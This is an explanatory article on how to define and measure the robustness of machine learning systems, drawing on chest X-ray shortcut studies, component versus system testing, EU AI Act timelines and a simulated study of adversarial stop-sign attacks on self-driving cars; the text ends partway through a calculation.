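# Where to Measure Robustness in a Machine Learning System, and What a Single Robustness Score Can Tell You

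## What is being measured when a machine learning system is called robust?

Robustness is the ability of a machine learning system to keep working acceptably when its inputs, its surroundings or its own construction change. A machine learning system is software whose behaviour comes largely from patterns in data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such systems often do well on their developers' test data and worse elsewhere. An image classifier that is accurate on sharp photographs may fail on blurred ones, and a diagnostic model may lose accuracy at a hospital that contributed no training data. Engineers, regulators and buyers therefore want to measure robustness, preferably with a single figure, as well as accuracy.

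The literature review *A.I. Robustness* (2022) found robustness ill-defined across the subfields that use the term, and Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, noted that it is missing from the indexes of three of the most influential machine learning textbooks. Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Robustness*, quote an international standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, which defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". This definition doesn't specify which circumstances or which performance, and a claim that a system is robust can't be checked until both are specified.

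### From the task to the action

Developers build a machine learning system in an ordered series of stages called a pipeline. Freiesleben and Grote begin the pipeline with the definition of the task: what the model should predict, from which inputs, with which examples as evidence and which errors to penalise. Defining the task can also involve choosing the label. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) audits models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and addresses the fact that a patient can have a positive laboratory test and an unremarkable image. Predicting the laboratory result is therefore a different task from predicting what a radiologist would see.

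The next stage is data collection and preparation. Developers gather examples, sometimes add altered copies such as mirrored or rotated images, and split the data into training, validation and test sets. To reproduce common practice, DeGrave and colleagues took their positive cases from a public collection of 408 X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, and their negative cases from one American hospital's archive of 112,120 X-rays. Any systematic difference between the two sources, in lettering or in how the patient stood, is then perfectly correlated with the diagnosis.

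During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error on the training data. To select a model, developers compare candidates on the validation data, then estimate the chosen model's error on the test data. That estimate is reliable only to the extent that future data resemble the data already collected. In deployment, the model receives live data, often with nobody checking the inputs, and its predictions can change the data it receives later. For example, if a hospital uses the model for triage, some patients may go elsewhere.

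The deployed system has several parts. In *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) trace an input from a sensor or data store through digital processing to the model, and the model's output to an outside system or person who acts on it. In a self-driving car, a camera image becomes pixels, the model labels them a stop sign, and the car stops. Most systems also have a post-processing step between the model and the decision. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) converted the raw scores of chest X-ray classifiers into calibrated probabilities, which are meant to match observed frequencies, and then applied fixed thresholds to get a yes or a no.

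For the COVID-19 model, the X-ray detector is the sensor. Preprocessing software sets the brightness range and resizes the image. The model then produces a score, and post-processing turns the score into a probability and compares it with a threshold. The decision is to flag the patient as a probable case. The action is what the ward does next, such as isolating the patient or ordering a laboratory test.

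Problems can arise at any of these points. The survey *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) places poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples, in the training and test data and wherever a developer retrains the model. It places evasion, in which an attacker disguises an input, at prediction. Problems can also arise without an attacker. According to *Adaptive Normalization Enhances the Generalization of Deep Learning Model*, earlier work shows that chest X-ray models are highly sensitive to differences in imaging source and preprocessing.

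### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

Freiesleben and Grote propose a definition with four blanks to fill in. The robustness target is the thing that is supposed to stay stable, and the robustness modifier is the thing that someone changes to see whether it does. The domain is the set of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is the amount of movement in the target that one is willing to accept. The target is robust to the modifier if no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance:

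$$\text{for all } m \in D_M:\quad d_T\big(T,\; T_{\,|\,do(M)=m}\big) \le \alpha_T$$

- $T$ is the target as it stands before anyone interferes, for example the model's accuracy at the hospital that supplied the training data.
- $M$ is the modifier, $m$ is one particular setting of it, and $D_M$ is the domain, the set of settings that count.
- $do(M)=m$ means that somebody sets $M$ to $m$. The notation comes from the study of causation, where it separates intervening from merely observing.
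- $T_{\,|\,do(M)=m}$ is the target after that intervention.
- $d_T$ is a distance between two values of the target, such as the difference between two accuracies.
- $\alpha_T$ is the tolerance, a number that is zero or larger.

In an invented example, a model has an AUC of 0.90 at its home hospital. AUC measures how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The modifier is the X-ray machine, the domain is four machines in neighbouring clinics, and the tolerance is a drop of 0.03. The model scores 0.89, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.82 on the four machines. It is not robust, because its score drops by 0.08 on the last one. Removing that machine from the domain or raising the tolerance to 0.10 would make the model count as robust without improving it.

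The $do$ in the formula matters because it distinguishes changing the machine from comparing two clinics that have different machines. Such a comparison also involves different patients, staff and years. Isolating the machine's effect would require imaging the same patients on both machines. Freiesleben and Grote do not require anyone to carry out this intervention, since the definition concerns what would happen if someone did. But an evaluator who only has data from the two clinics has tested robustness to a change of clinic and should describe the result that way.

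A modifier must also come before its target in the pipeline, because a change can only affect later steps. New X-ray machines in a clinic cannot alter an error rate that the developers computed last year on stored images. Moving the threshold can flip a decision, but it doesn't change the score or the image, so a claim that the score is robust to the threshold would be true but uninformative. The triage case also follows this rule, because the predictions there change the data from later patients.

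A modifier applied earlier in the system than the point of measurement may still have no effect there. Badea and colleagues showed this with two public chest X-ray classifiers. The last layer of each computes its outputs as $Wh+b$, where $h$ is a list of 1,024 numbers that represent the image inside the network, and $W$ and $b$ are fixed. If one adds to $h$ a change $\delta$ for which $W\delta=0$, then $W(h+\delta)+b=Wh+b$, so the outputs do not change. The team made six such changes. A monitor on a compressed version of the internal numbers detected all six, while a monitor on the outputs detected none. The outputs are robust to this modifier only in the trivial sense that it cannot affect them.

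Jensen and colleagues hold that robustness is relative and continuous rather than yes-or-no, so a system is only more or less robust than an alternative. They argue that a change in conditions can make the task itself harder, in which case even a perfect system would do worse. A heavily blurred X-ray contains less information, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole drop in performance to the model. A yes-or-no definition also allows comparison, because once the domain is fixed, systems can be ranked by the smallest tolerance each could meet. But that number reflects the worst case in the domain, while most published robustness scores are averages.

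### One X-ray model, three tests

The audit by DeGrave and colleagues contains several target and modifier pairs, though they did not use those terms. In one pair, the target is the model's overall performance and the modifier is the source of the images. To test it, a model is trained on one collection, and its AUC is measured on held-out images from that collection and on images from a different hospital system. DeGrave and colleagues report that half of the predictive performance was lost on the images from the other system. Few developers had checked for such a loss. *A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* counted 23 studies of COVID-19 imaging, of which seven used an independent dataset. Only one of the 11 chest X-ray studies did.

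The target can also be a single prediction, and the modifier the small letter that tells a radiologist which side of the body is which. These side markers differed in style between the positive and negative collections. The researchers swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image and recorded the change in the model's output, using swaps of 1,000 random patches of the same size as a control. The positive image's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 and the negative image's rose by 13.85. This means the odds fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one, after a change with no medical meaning. Because the test used one pair of images, it shows that the model can rely on the marker but not how often it does. The swap isolates the cause far better than the change of hospital, since nothing else in the image changed.

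In a third pair, the target is an explanation. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction, and the method used here computes it by comparing the image with a set of background images. When the researchers replaced the background set, drawn from the training data, with images from the external collection, the maps they checked were similar. The explanation was robust to that modifier, and it continued to show that the model attended to side markers and image corners as well as to lungs.

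The same line of models fails two tests and passes one without contradiction, because each test measures something different. The tests also differ in how much a pass shows. DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts (features that correlate with the label but have no bearing on the disease) carry over between hospitals, as patient positioning did in their data. A model could therefore keep its AUC at a new hospital while still relying on how patients were positioned.

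Stability is not always welcome. When the team replaced their network with simpler ones, the gap between performance on internal and external data did not shrink, so the gap itself was robust to the choice of architecture. Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that architecture had a limited impact, whereas changing the data and collecting better data had a large one. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports his point about data. It found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available X-ray dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

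*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same problem in a newer model, using the image component of a model trained on X-rays and medical text. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the suspected shortcut was the chest drain that doctors insert to treat one. AUC hardly depended on the drain (0.840 with, 0.812 without). The predicted probabilities were overconfident in both groups, and the model's confidence diverged between the groups in the later layers of the network. However, three of the five images the researchers checked by eye had incorrect drain labels, so the evidence for a shortcut is suggestive at best. The overconfidence in both groups also illustrates that a target can be stable because it is poor everywhere, which is why Freiesleben and Grote consider robustness worth analysing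 only once a model performs well under its original conditions.

### Corruptions, natural shifts and attacks

Most robustness tests change the input, and researchers sort these changes, or perturbations, into three main families.

A corruption, such as blur, degrades the input without anyone intending to cause an error. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) describes common corruptions as those that change an image's appearance without changing its meaning, and counts a network as robust to one when it performs nearly as well on corrupted samples as on clean ones. The best-known test set, ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity each.

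A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) uses "natural" only for shifts that arise in real images without synthetic modification. The move to a new hospital is a natural shift because the differences in the X-rays come from different staff, patients and equipment rather than from editing.

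An adversarial perturbation is a change that an opponent chooses to make the system fail. Testing for it requires a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can alter. In *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020) computed a single faint pattern that an attacker could add to any chest X-ray, with a magnitude 2% of an average image's. Across two versions of a COVID-19 classifier, the pattern fooled the model on between 85.7% and 87.4% of test images, most of which the model then labelled as COVID-19. Random noise of the same magnitude fooled the same classifiers on between 13.4% and 22.1% of images. The two tests differed only in how the change was chosen.

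That study defines its fooling rate as the share of images that do not receive their true label, which would measure accuracy. However, the reported figure seems to count predictions that changed, which measures stability, because random noise at half the strength gave a rate of only 0.4% on a model that already mislabels 7.4% of clean test images.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* puts the contrast between corruptions and attacks into two formulas. Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer to input $x$, and $y$ for the correct answer. Corruption robustness is

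$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,P(f(c(x))=y)\,\big]$$

the probability of a correct answer averaged over corruptions $c$ from a collection $C$. Adversarial robustness is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\; P(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

the probability of a correct answer under the most damaging perturbation $\delta$ whose size stays below a small budget $b$. (As written, one $\delta$ serves for every image, as in the X-ray attack; many tests let the attacker pick a new one each time.) The first formula forgives a rare disaster if the other cases go well. The second ignores everything except the worst perturbation within the budget.

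### From many results to one number

An aggregate score is one number computed from many results. ImageNet-C yields 75 error rates for each model, which its users commonly condense into a mean corruption error. People who test attacks report an attack success rate, the share of goals or attempts that succeeded. These numbers are convenient, but each leaves out information. In the invented example of the four X-ray machines, the average AUC is 0.8725, which is 0.0275 below the home hospital's and so within the tolerance of 0.03. Under the definition, however, the system is not robust, because failure in any one setting in the domain is enough to break robustness.

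Robustness rankings can change with the type of image corruption. *LXNet* compares chest X-ray classifiers, including a model of the same name. The LXNet model held up well under moderate blur, while ResNet50V2, an established network, degraded more sharply. Under noise, ResNet50V2 was the most stable. Which of the two is more robust overall depends on how much weight blur should get relative to noise, which can't be determined from the images.

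Anyone who calls a system robust assumes answers to two questions. The first is where to test, which includes the stage of the pipeline, the part of the deployed system, and the changes to test against. The second is what the pooled score means, and whether it describes the system's behaviour well enough to rank the system against others or accept it for use.

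## How do evaluators choose the stage, the component and the perturbation?

An evaluator can decide where to test by working backwards from a harmful failure, such as a patient going untreated. The evaluator finds the stage of the pipeline where that failure would become visible, traces it back to the earlier stages that could cause it, and picks perturbations that can occur at those stages. Many tests instead start with whatever blurred or noisy images are already available, and may measure a failure that nobody was worried about.

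### From the harm back to its causes

Eye screening in Thailand shows why the order matters. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease during its development but could not grade many of the retinal photographs from Thai clinics, because staff took them in poor light. The harm, a patient with eye disease going untreated, becomes visible at the referral, near the end of the pipeline. A missed referral can come from a wrong grade, a badly set threshold, a photograph that the model can't grade or a dim examination room. The perturbation to test is therefore lower light in the room. A test that measured accuracy only on gradable photographs would have missed the problem.

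Security assessors follow a similar route. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. The assessors first establish the purpose of the whole system, the model's role in it, and the threat models. They then look for access points, the places where someone could influence the model, which are generally in the pipeline that feeds it data and carries away its results. Finally, they try out the attacks, record the effects on the model and everything downstream, and judge how badly each attack undermines the system's purpose.

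Such a search can find causes that no input test would find. An attacker could swap the saved model file, change the threshold at which the system acts, or alter the data on its way to the model. Smith and colleagues note that these methods are less sophisticated than attacks on the model itself. Someone who raised the threshold in the settings file of a COVID-19 classifier could make it miss many cases without altering any X-rays.

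The harm also determines which measure of performance has to stay stable. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, call the two halves of the choice "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", which correspond to the target and the modifier. In one of their examples, a child-safety filter that selects harmless videos needs high precision, so that nearly everything it lets through is harmless, even if it blocks many acceptable videos. A shoplifting detector may instead need high recall, so that it catches most shoplifters, even if it raises false alarms. If an evaluator tracked only the filter's overall accuracy, a perturbation could cause the filter to let violent videos through while the score hardly changed.

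Once the evaluator has stated the requirement for the whole system, developers can derive requirements for its parts. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) treats this derivation as the way to focus component tests. It gives the example of a product that should share a computer with other products without harming their performance. No test of a single model can establish this, but developers can derive limits on the model's running time and memory use, which the paper counts among the things they can test.

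### Perturbations that can occur there

Freiesleben and Grote offer four questions for finding the relevant perturbations. All four are about the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs the system receives in use.

- **Is it similar to the training distribution?** If the X-rays will come from other machines, the evaluator should test on images from those machines. A "yes" doesn't rule out shortcuts, since a model trained on a small sample in which most COVID-19 patients happened to be women might rely on the shape of the pelvis.
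- **Does it change over time?** Dry cough and loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020 but less common with the variants of 2022. An evaluator can train a model on earlier records and test it on later ones, then repeat the test after release.
- **Does the environment adapt strategically, at the expense of the model's performance?** If so, random noise is too weak a test, and the evaluator needs a threat model and adversarial perturbations.
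- **Does the model itself affect the environment?** Freiesleben and Grote describe a loan model that was fair at first but later gave marginalised groups higher interest rates, because more privileged applicants had learned to game it. Stored records do not react to predictions, so a fixed test set can't reveal this. It takes a simulation of the applicants, a limited trial or monitoring after release.

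The answers differ between applications. Attacks matter a great deal for a self-driving car but may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. The epidemiologist has more reason to worry about the fourth question, since people may change their behaviour after reading the forecast.

Tamponi and colleagues narrow the choice further by looking at the use case, the data and the model. For CT scans, plausible perturbations include a different scanner, a larger patient or another radiation dose. For text, they include typos, substituted words and changes of style. The model matters because design choices affect its weaknesses. For example, batch normalisation, a common training technique, improves accuracy but makes some models more vulnerable to attack.

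A draft international standard on statistical tests of neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes two ways to list the conditions to test. In the top-down approach, evaluators start from the intended conditions of use and break them down, for example into weather, lighting and road surface for an autonomous vehicle. In the bottom-up approach, they start from failures in the field and work out which conditions produced them. Evaluators can take the top-down approach before anyone has used the system, but it is limited to conditions they can imagine. The bottom-up approach can reveal conditions they did not expect, but only after those conditions have caused failures.

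The draft requires evaluators to test perturbations separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations, because a camera may work in rain and at dusk but fail in rain at dusk. Evaluators must also say whether each condition belongs to the intended domain. If a speech recogniser is designed for the German spoken in Germany, a poor microphone is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside it. Testing Austrian speech can still be useful, but a failure there doesn't mean the system fell short of its design. Finally, the draft requires evaluators to fix the tolerance before the assessment begins, so that nobody can widen it afterwards to fit the result.

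### What component tests and system tests buy

A component-level test usually runs the model on stored data and compares its outputs with the correct ones. The test takes few resources and is repeatable, and when the model fails it, the evaluator knows which part failed. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) likens it to unit testing, in which programmers check the pieces of ordinary software one at a time. A system-level test runs the whole system and evaluates the outcome of its actions.

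*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tested the same steering network offline and online in 50 random simulated driving scenarios. The offline test gave the network stored images and recorded its average steering error, counting anything under about 2.5 degrees as acceptable. The online test let the network steer a simulated car and recorded how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane. A small steering error in the online test moves the car slightly, so the next image shows the road from a worse position, whereas an error on a stored image has no effect on later images. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) found offline tests considerably less expensive but often unable to find faulty behaviour, because errors do not accumulate in them.

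System tests have their own weaknesses. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists as an open problem that whole driving systems are slow and expensive to run, and counts more than 30 papers that try to bridge the gap between simulation and real roads. The outcome also depends on the scenario. A car that recognises a stop sign late may still avoid a crash if it is approaching the junction slowly on an empty road, but may crash in fast traffic. Evaluators can't tell from a crash alone whether the camera, the detector, the planner or the brakes caused it.

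A component test is worth repeating on the version of the model that will be released. Developers often convert a model to another software format before release, or quantise it, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it fits on a phone. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, warn that quality guarantees for the original model do not necessarily hold for the converted one, which may be less accurate and less robust. They cite an analysis of 304 deployment faults that developers had discussed online, of which 185 arose while converting a model or integrating it with other software. The ISO/IEC draft recommends a similar check after any change to the arithmetic or the surrounding software.

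### From component failure to system failure

The law of total probability links the two levels:

$$P(S)=P(C)\,P(S\mid C)+P(W)\,P(S\mid W)$$

- $S$ is the event that the system fails.
- $C$ is the event that the component fails, and $W$ the event that it works, so $P(W)=1-P(C)$.
- $P(S\mid C)$ is the probability that the system fails when the component has failed.
- $P(S\mid W)$ is the probability that the system fails although the component has worked.

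Suppose a component fails 40% of the time and the system never fails while the component works, so the last term is zero. If the rest of the system catches all but 2% of the component's failures, the system fails with probability $0.40\times0.02=0.008$, or 0.8%. If it misses 60% of them, the probability is $0.40\times0.60=0.24$, or 24%. The component test gives 40% in both cases, but the system's failure rate differs by a factor of 30.

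A component test estimates only $P(C)$. If a component fails 40% of the time and nothing else is known, the system's failure rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. Assuming that the last term is zero lowers the upper limit to 40%. Ranking components by failure rate can mislead for the same reason. If a component fails 5% of the time and the system fails in 60% of those cases, the component's failures produce a system failure rate of 3%. This is higher than the 0.8% above, although the component fails only one-eighth as often.

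The last term is worth measuring too. If the system fails 5% of the time when the component works, then $0.60\times0.05$ adds three percentage points, raising the 0.8% to 3.8%. Nearly four fifths of the failures then happen while the component is working, so improving the component would do little to prevent them.

Both events must refer to the same unit, such as one approach to one stop sign. A detector might miss the sign in 40% of camera frames, but the evaluator has to count failures per approach rather than calculate them from that rate, because misses are rarely independent. Glare that spoils one frame usually spoils the next, so ten misses in a row will usually be more common than the one in 10,000 approaches that independence would imply. The conditional rates also apply only to the scenarios tested, because they change with speed, traffic and weather.

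### Finding the faulty part by substitution

A high value of $P(S\mid C)$ doesn't prove that the component causes the system's failures. Heavy rain may blind a sign detector and also lengthen the car's braking distance. The detector and the car would then fail together, even on runs where a perfect detector would not have prevented the car's failure.

To find out how much a component contributes, an evaluator can replace its output with the correct output, leave everything else unchanged and measure the system again. In the notation of the previous section, this estimates $P(S\mid do(W))$, the failure rate when the evaluator makes the component work, rather than $P(S\mid W)$, the failure rate on the runs where it happened to work.

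In an invented example, a simulated car fails to stop at the sign in 24 of 100 rainy runs. The evaluator repeats the runs but gives the planner the sign's true position, which the simulator knows, instead of the detector's output. The car now fails in 6 runs, so a perfect detector would prevent 18 failures. The evaluator then restores the detector and corrects only the estimate of the car's speed, and the car fails in 20 runs. With both corrections, it never fails. The single corrections prevent 18 and 4 failures, or 22 in total. The other two failures are prevented only when both parts are corrected, so testing each correction separately would have left them unexplained.

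The same method works on an X-ray system. If cropping the images by hand restores the accuracy lost with automatic cropping, the fault is in the preprocessing, and retraining the model would be the wrong fix.

Substitution requires the correct output, which is easy to get in a simulator but laborious to get on a real road. Because the car's later camera images depend on its earlier movements, the evaluator has to run the scenario again rather than edit a recording. Perfect outputs can also make a good detector look harmful, since a planner tuned to a detector that reports low confidence may brake too sharply when the detections are flawless. The result is more safely treated as an estimate of what a perfect part would achieve in this system, which no achievable repair will quite match.

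In fault injection, the opposite procedure, the evaluator deliberately feeds a wrong output into the next stage and observes whether the system copes, which estimates $P(S\mid do(C))$. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, a review of 262 papers on validating AI agents, connect fault injection with two weaknesses of classical testing. Failures often come from how parts work together, and conditions in use are less stable than those on a test bench. Injection can also test a safeguard against failures of a component that rarely fails. The result depends on which fault is injected, because a system may survive a missing detection but not a confident false one.

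### What standards and the law require, and at which level

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies the ISO/IEC definition of robustness to whole systems. It adds that a system in an unexpected setting should still minimise potential harm to people. An evaluator cannot judge that from a model's error rate, because the harm depends on what happens after the prediction. The framework leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. NIST is revising the framework. The instructions for the revision that *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) now mentions concern misinformation, diversity and climate change rather than robustness.

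NIST has also drafted a method for making the choice. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), organisations following the August draft work through four stages to build an evaluation from their own objectives instead of using a one-size-fits-all test. The comment period ran until 6 October 2026, so the text may still change.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series works mainly at the level of the neural network, which is one component of a system. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) gives an overview of assessment methods and sets no requirements. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a network keeps its performance when conditions vary within a defined local range. Part 3, a draft, covers statistical methods. In a few places, the series goes beyond single predictions. For example, it covers reachability, which is whether an agent controlled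 by the network could end up in a dangerous state. It also covers robustness through handing control to a human operator, where the evaluator tests whether the system detects that it should hand over.

European law sets robustness requirements for the whole system. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and providers of systems that keep learning must reduce the risk of biased outputs from feedback loops. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads the article as a duty concerning how the deployed system behaves under interference, rather than a duty to protect the underlying model from theft. The original proposal, which *The Dangers of Computational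 Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes, referred to faults in the system or its environment and listed backup and fail-safe plans as possible remedies, neither of which would improve a model's score on perturbed images.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. The National Law Review reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 15.

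| High-risk system | Examples | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems (Annex III) | employment, education, credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems inside regulated products (Annex I) | medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The date for stand-alone systems was previously 2 August 2026. Machinery is an exception to the second row because the Omnibus moves AI in machines to the machinery regulation. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery regulation.

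Article 15 contains no metrics, perturbations or pass marks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) translates it into checks an assessor could carry out, including stress tests, drift detection, calibration of the model's confidence and a way to transfer control to a human. Tamponi and colleagues object that general standards leave providers too much room for arbitrary choices. They note that the overview in Part 1 was the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted when they wrote. They want sector-specific standards that identify the relevant risks at each stage of the lifecycle. Their case is strong because a provider could meet every threshold for a neural network and still have no evidence about the system that Article 15 regulates.

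Research practice has a similar imbalance. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found significant research on testing the model separately, but only limited work on testing after integration or deployment. They also observed that test engineers often use the same metrics as model builders, although builders want to know how well a model has learned and testers want to know whether the system meets its users' needs. Mirto and colleagues report a different gap for AI agents. Only 14 of the 262 papers they counted dealt mainly with whether evidence stays valid over time, and they did not judge the papers' quality.

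Evaluators concentrate on components more in some fields than in others. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* covers more than 90 papers on system-level tests, many of which use techniques that researchers first applied to single modules. In driving, a whole system can fail safely in a simulator, and failures such as leaving the road are easy to recognise. Hospitals lack both advantages when they want to test how staff respond to a wrong diagnosis.

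## Does a failing component mean a failing system?

Small component errors can be enough to make a system fail, but a system can also keep working when one of its components fails. The clearest evidence of this comes from self-driving cars. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether published attacks, which use a printed pattern on a stop sign to make an object detector overlook it, would make a car run the sign. The most successful attack hid the sign from its detector 71.2% of the time on average, yet the simulated car stopped every time.

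### Five attacks and no violations

The researchers tested five attack-detector pairs. They printed full-size stop signs carrying the attack patterns, put them beside a real road and filmed them along the driving direction, from 45 metres away to 4 metres. They divided this range into nine distance bands, ran the film through the detectors and calculated each detection rate from at least 400 frames. Earlier studies had moved the camera straight towards the sign, which a car in its lane doesn't do.

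The rest of the test took place in a driving simulator. The team passed the sign's true position to the driving software and deleted it as often as the detector had missed the sign in the filmed footage. If the attack succeeded in 60% of the frames in one band, the simulator dropped each detection there with a probability of 60%. The remaining detections went to a tracker, which links detections across frames and keeps objects in memory for a while. A planner then decided where to stop, and a controller operated the brakes and steering.

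The car approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed, from varying starting positions. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line. At the component level, the attacks' average success rates were 71.2% on the YOLO v2 detector, 53.1% and 53.3% for two attacks on YOLO v3, 41.0% on YOLO v5 and 5.2% on Faster R-CNN. None of the 150 attacked runs ended in a violation. In the formula linking component and system failure, the result therefore depended almost entirely on how the rest of the car handled a missed detection.

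### The stretch of road that mattered

The car runs the sign only if it has no record of it at the last point where it can still brake in time. Wang and colleagues put this minimum braking distance at around 15 metres for 30 mph and 20 metres for 35 mph. Misses after that point make no difference, and earlier misses matter only if the detector keeps missing the sign until the car reaches that point.

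In the team's example, the first attack on YOLO v3, the car was travelling at 30 mph. The detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames when the car was between 15 and 20 metres away. The tracker registered the sign before the car reached the braking point, and the car stopped. Most of the misses behind the 53.1% average happened further from the sign.

The table shows how often two of the detectors missed the sign in each band, calculated from the paper's detection rates.

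| Distance to sign | YOLO v2, clean sign | YOLO v2, attacked sign | YOLO v5, clean sign | YOLO v5, attacked sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% | 1.3% | 11.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 10.6% | 51.6% |
| 30–35 m | 100% | 100% | 47.7% | 96.1% |
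| 35–40 m | 100% | 100% | 74.7% | 100% |
| 40–45 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain average | 66.4% | 71.2% | 26.0% | 41.0% |

The attack on YOLO v2 scored an average of 71.2%, but a clean stop sign would score 66.4% on the same measure. The detector never found the clean sign from beyond 20 metres, so the average counts the attack as successful in five distance bands where the detector would have missed the sign anyway. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one. The attack on YOLO v5 had a lower score but a larger effect, raising the average by 15 points instead of 5. Nearly all of that effect was beyond 20 metres, where the car still had time to detect the sign later.

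The team also averaged over only the distances it considered critical for stopping. The rates for three of the attacks fell from 71.2% to 33.1%, from 53.3% to 33.8%, and from 41.0% to 26.6%. The first two swapped places, but the 0.7-point gap between them is too small to mean much.

### Other attacks, other brakes

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the whole car, focusing on the distances where failing to detect the sign could still affect whether the car stopped. The violation rate rose from zero to around 70%, averaged over six combinations of detector and speed. Results varied widely between combinations. With YOLO v5, the car ran the sign in all ten runs at 35 mph and in eight of ten at 30 mph, but in only one of ten at 25 mph, even after an extra adjustment to the attack.

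The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 had an average component success rate of 62.3%. The original attack on YOLO v2 had a higher rate, 71.2%, but never caused a violation. The comparison is rough because the detectors differ, but ranking the two attacks by component success rate would wrongly make the original look like the greater threat.

The original zero therefore applied only to attacks that researchers had optimised against a detector alone, and the car could still be vulnerable to an attacker who takes the tracker and the brakes into account. A component test can overstate the danger to a system, but a system-level test that uses a fixed set of old attacks can understate it.

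The zero result also depended on the car's settings. For YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the team varied how hard the car braked and how many missed frames it took for the tracker to drop an object. With gentle braking of 3.4 m/s², the original attack caused violations in 20% of runs when the tracker dropped the sign after six missed frames, and in 50% when it dropped the sign after five. With hard braking of 6.0 m/s², the attack caused no violations at either tracker setting.

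The distance table suggests why. A car braking at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. From 35 mph, or 15.6 m/s, this is about 20 metres with hard braking and 36 metres with gentle braking. By the time the car is 20 metres from the sign, it has just crossed a band in which the detector found the attacked sign in 88.2% of frames. At 36 metres, the detector has not yet found the sign at all. But YOLO v5 also missed the clean sign in about three quarters of frames at that distance, and the paper gives no violation rate for a clean sign under these settings, so some of those violations might have happened without an attack.

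The result for stop signs did not hold for pedestrians. In the same simulator, an existing attack printed on a T-shirt without redesign led to collisions in around 47% of runs. The rate ranged from zero for two detectors at 25 mph to 100% for YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph.

### Random misses and small samples

The study's main limitation is that the simulator dropped detections at random, independently in each frame. Real misses, such as those caused by glare, tend to occur in consecutive frames. A tracker handles scattered misses well but long gaps badly, so random drops make the car look more robust than it is.

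Suppose a detector misses the sign in 60% of frames, and consider a stretch of 30 frames, which lasts 1.5 seconds at 20 frames per second. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing all 30 is

$$0.6^{30}\approx 2.2\times10^{-7}$$

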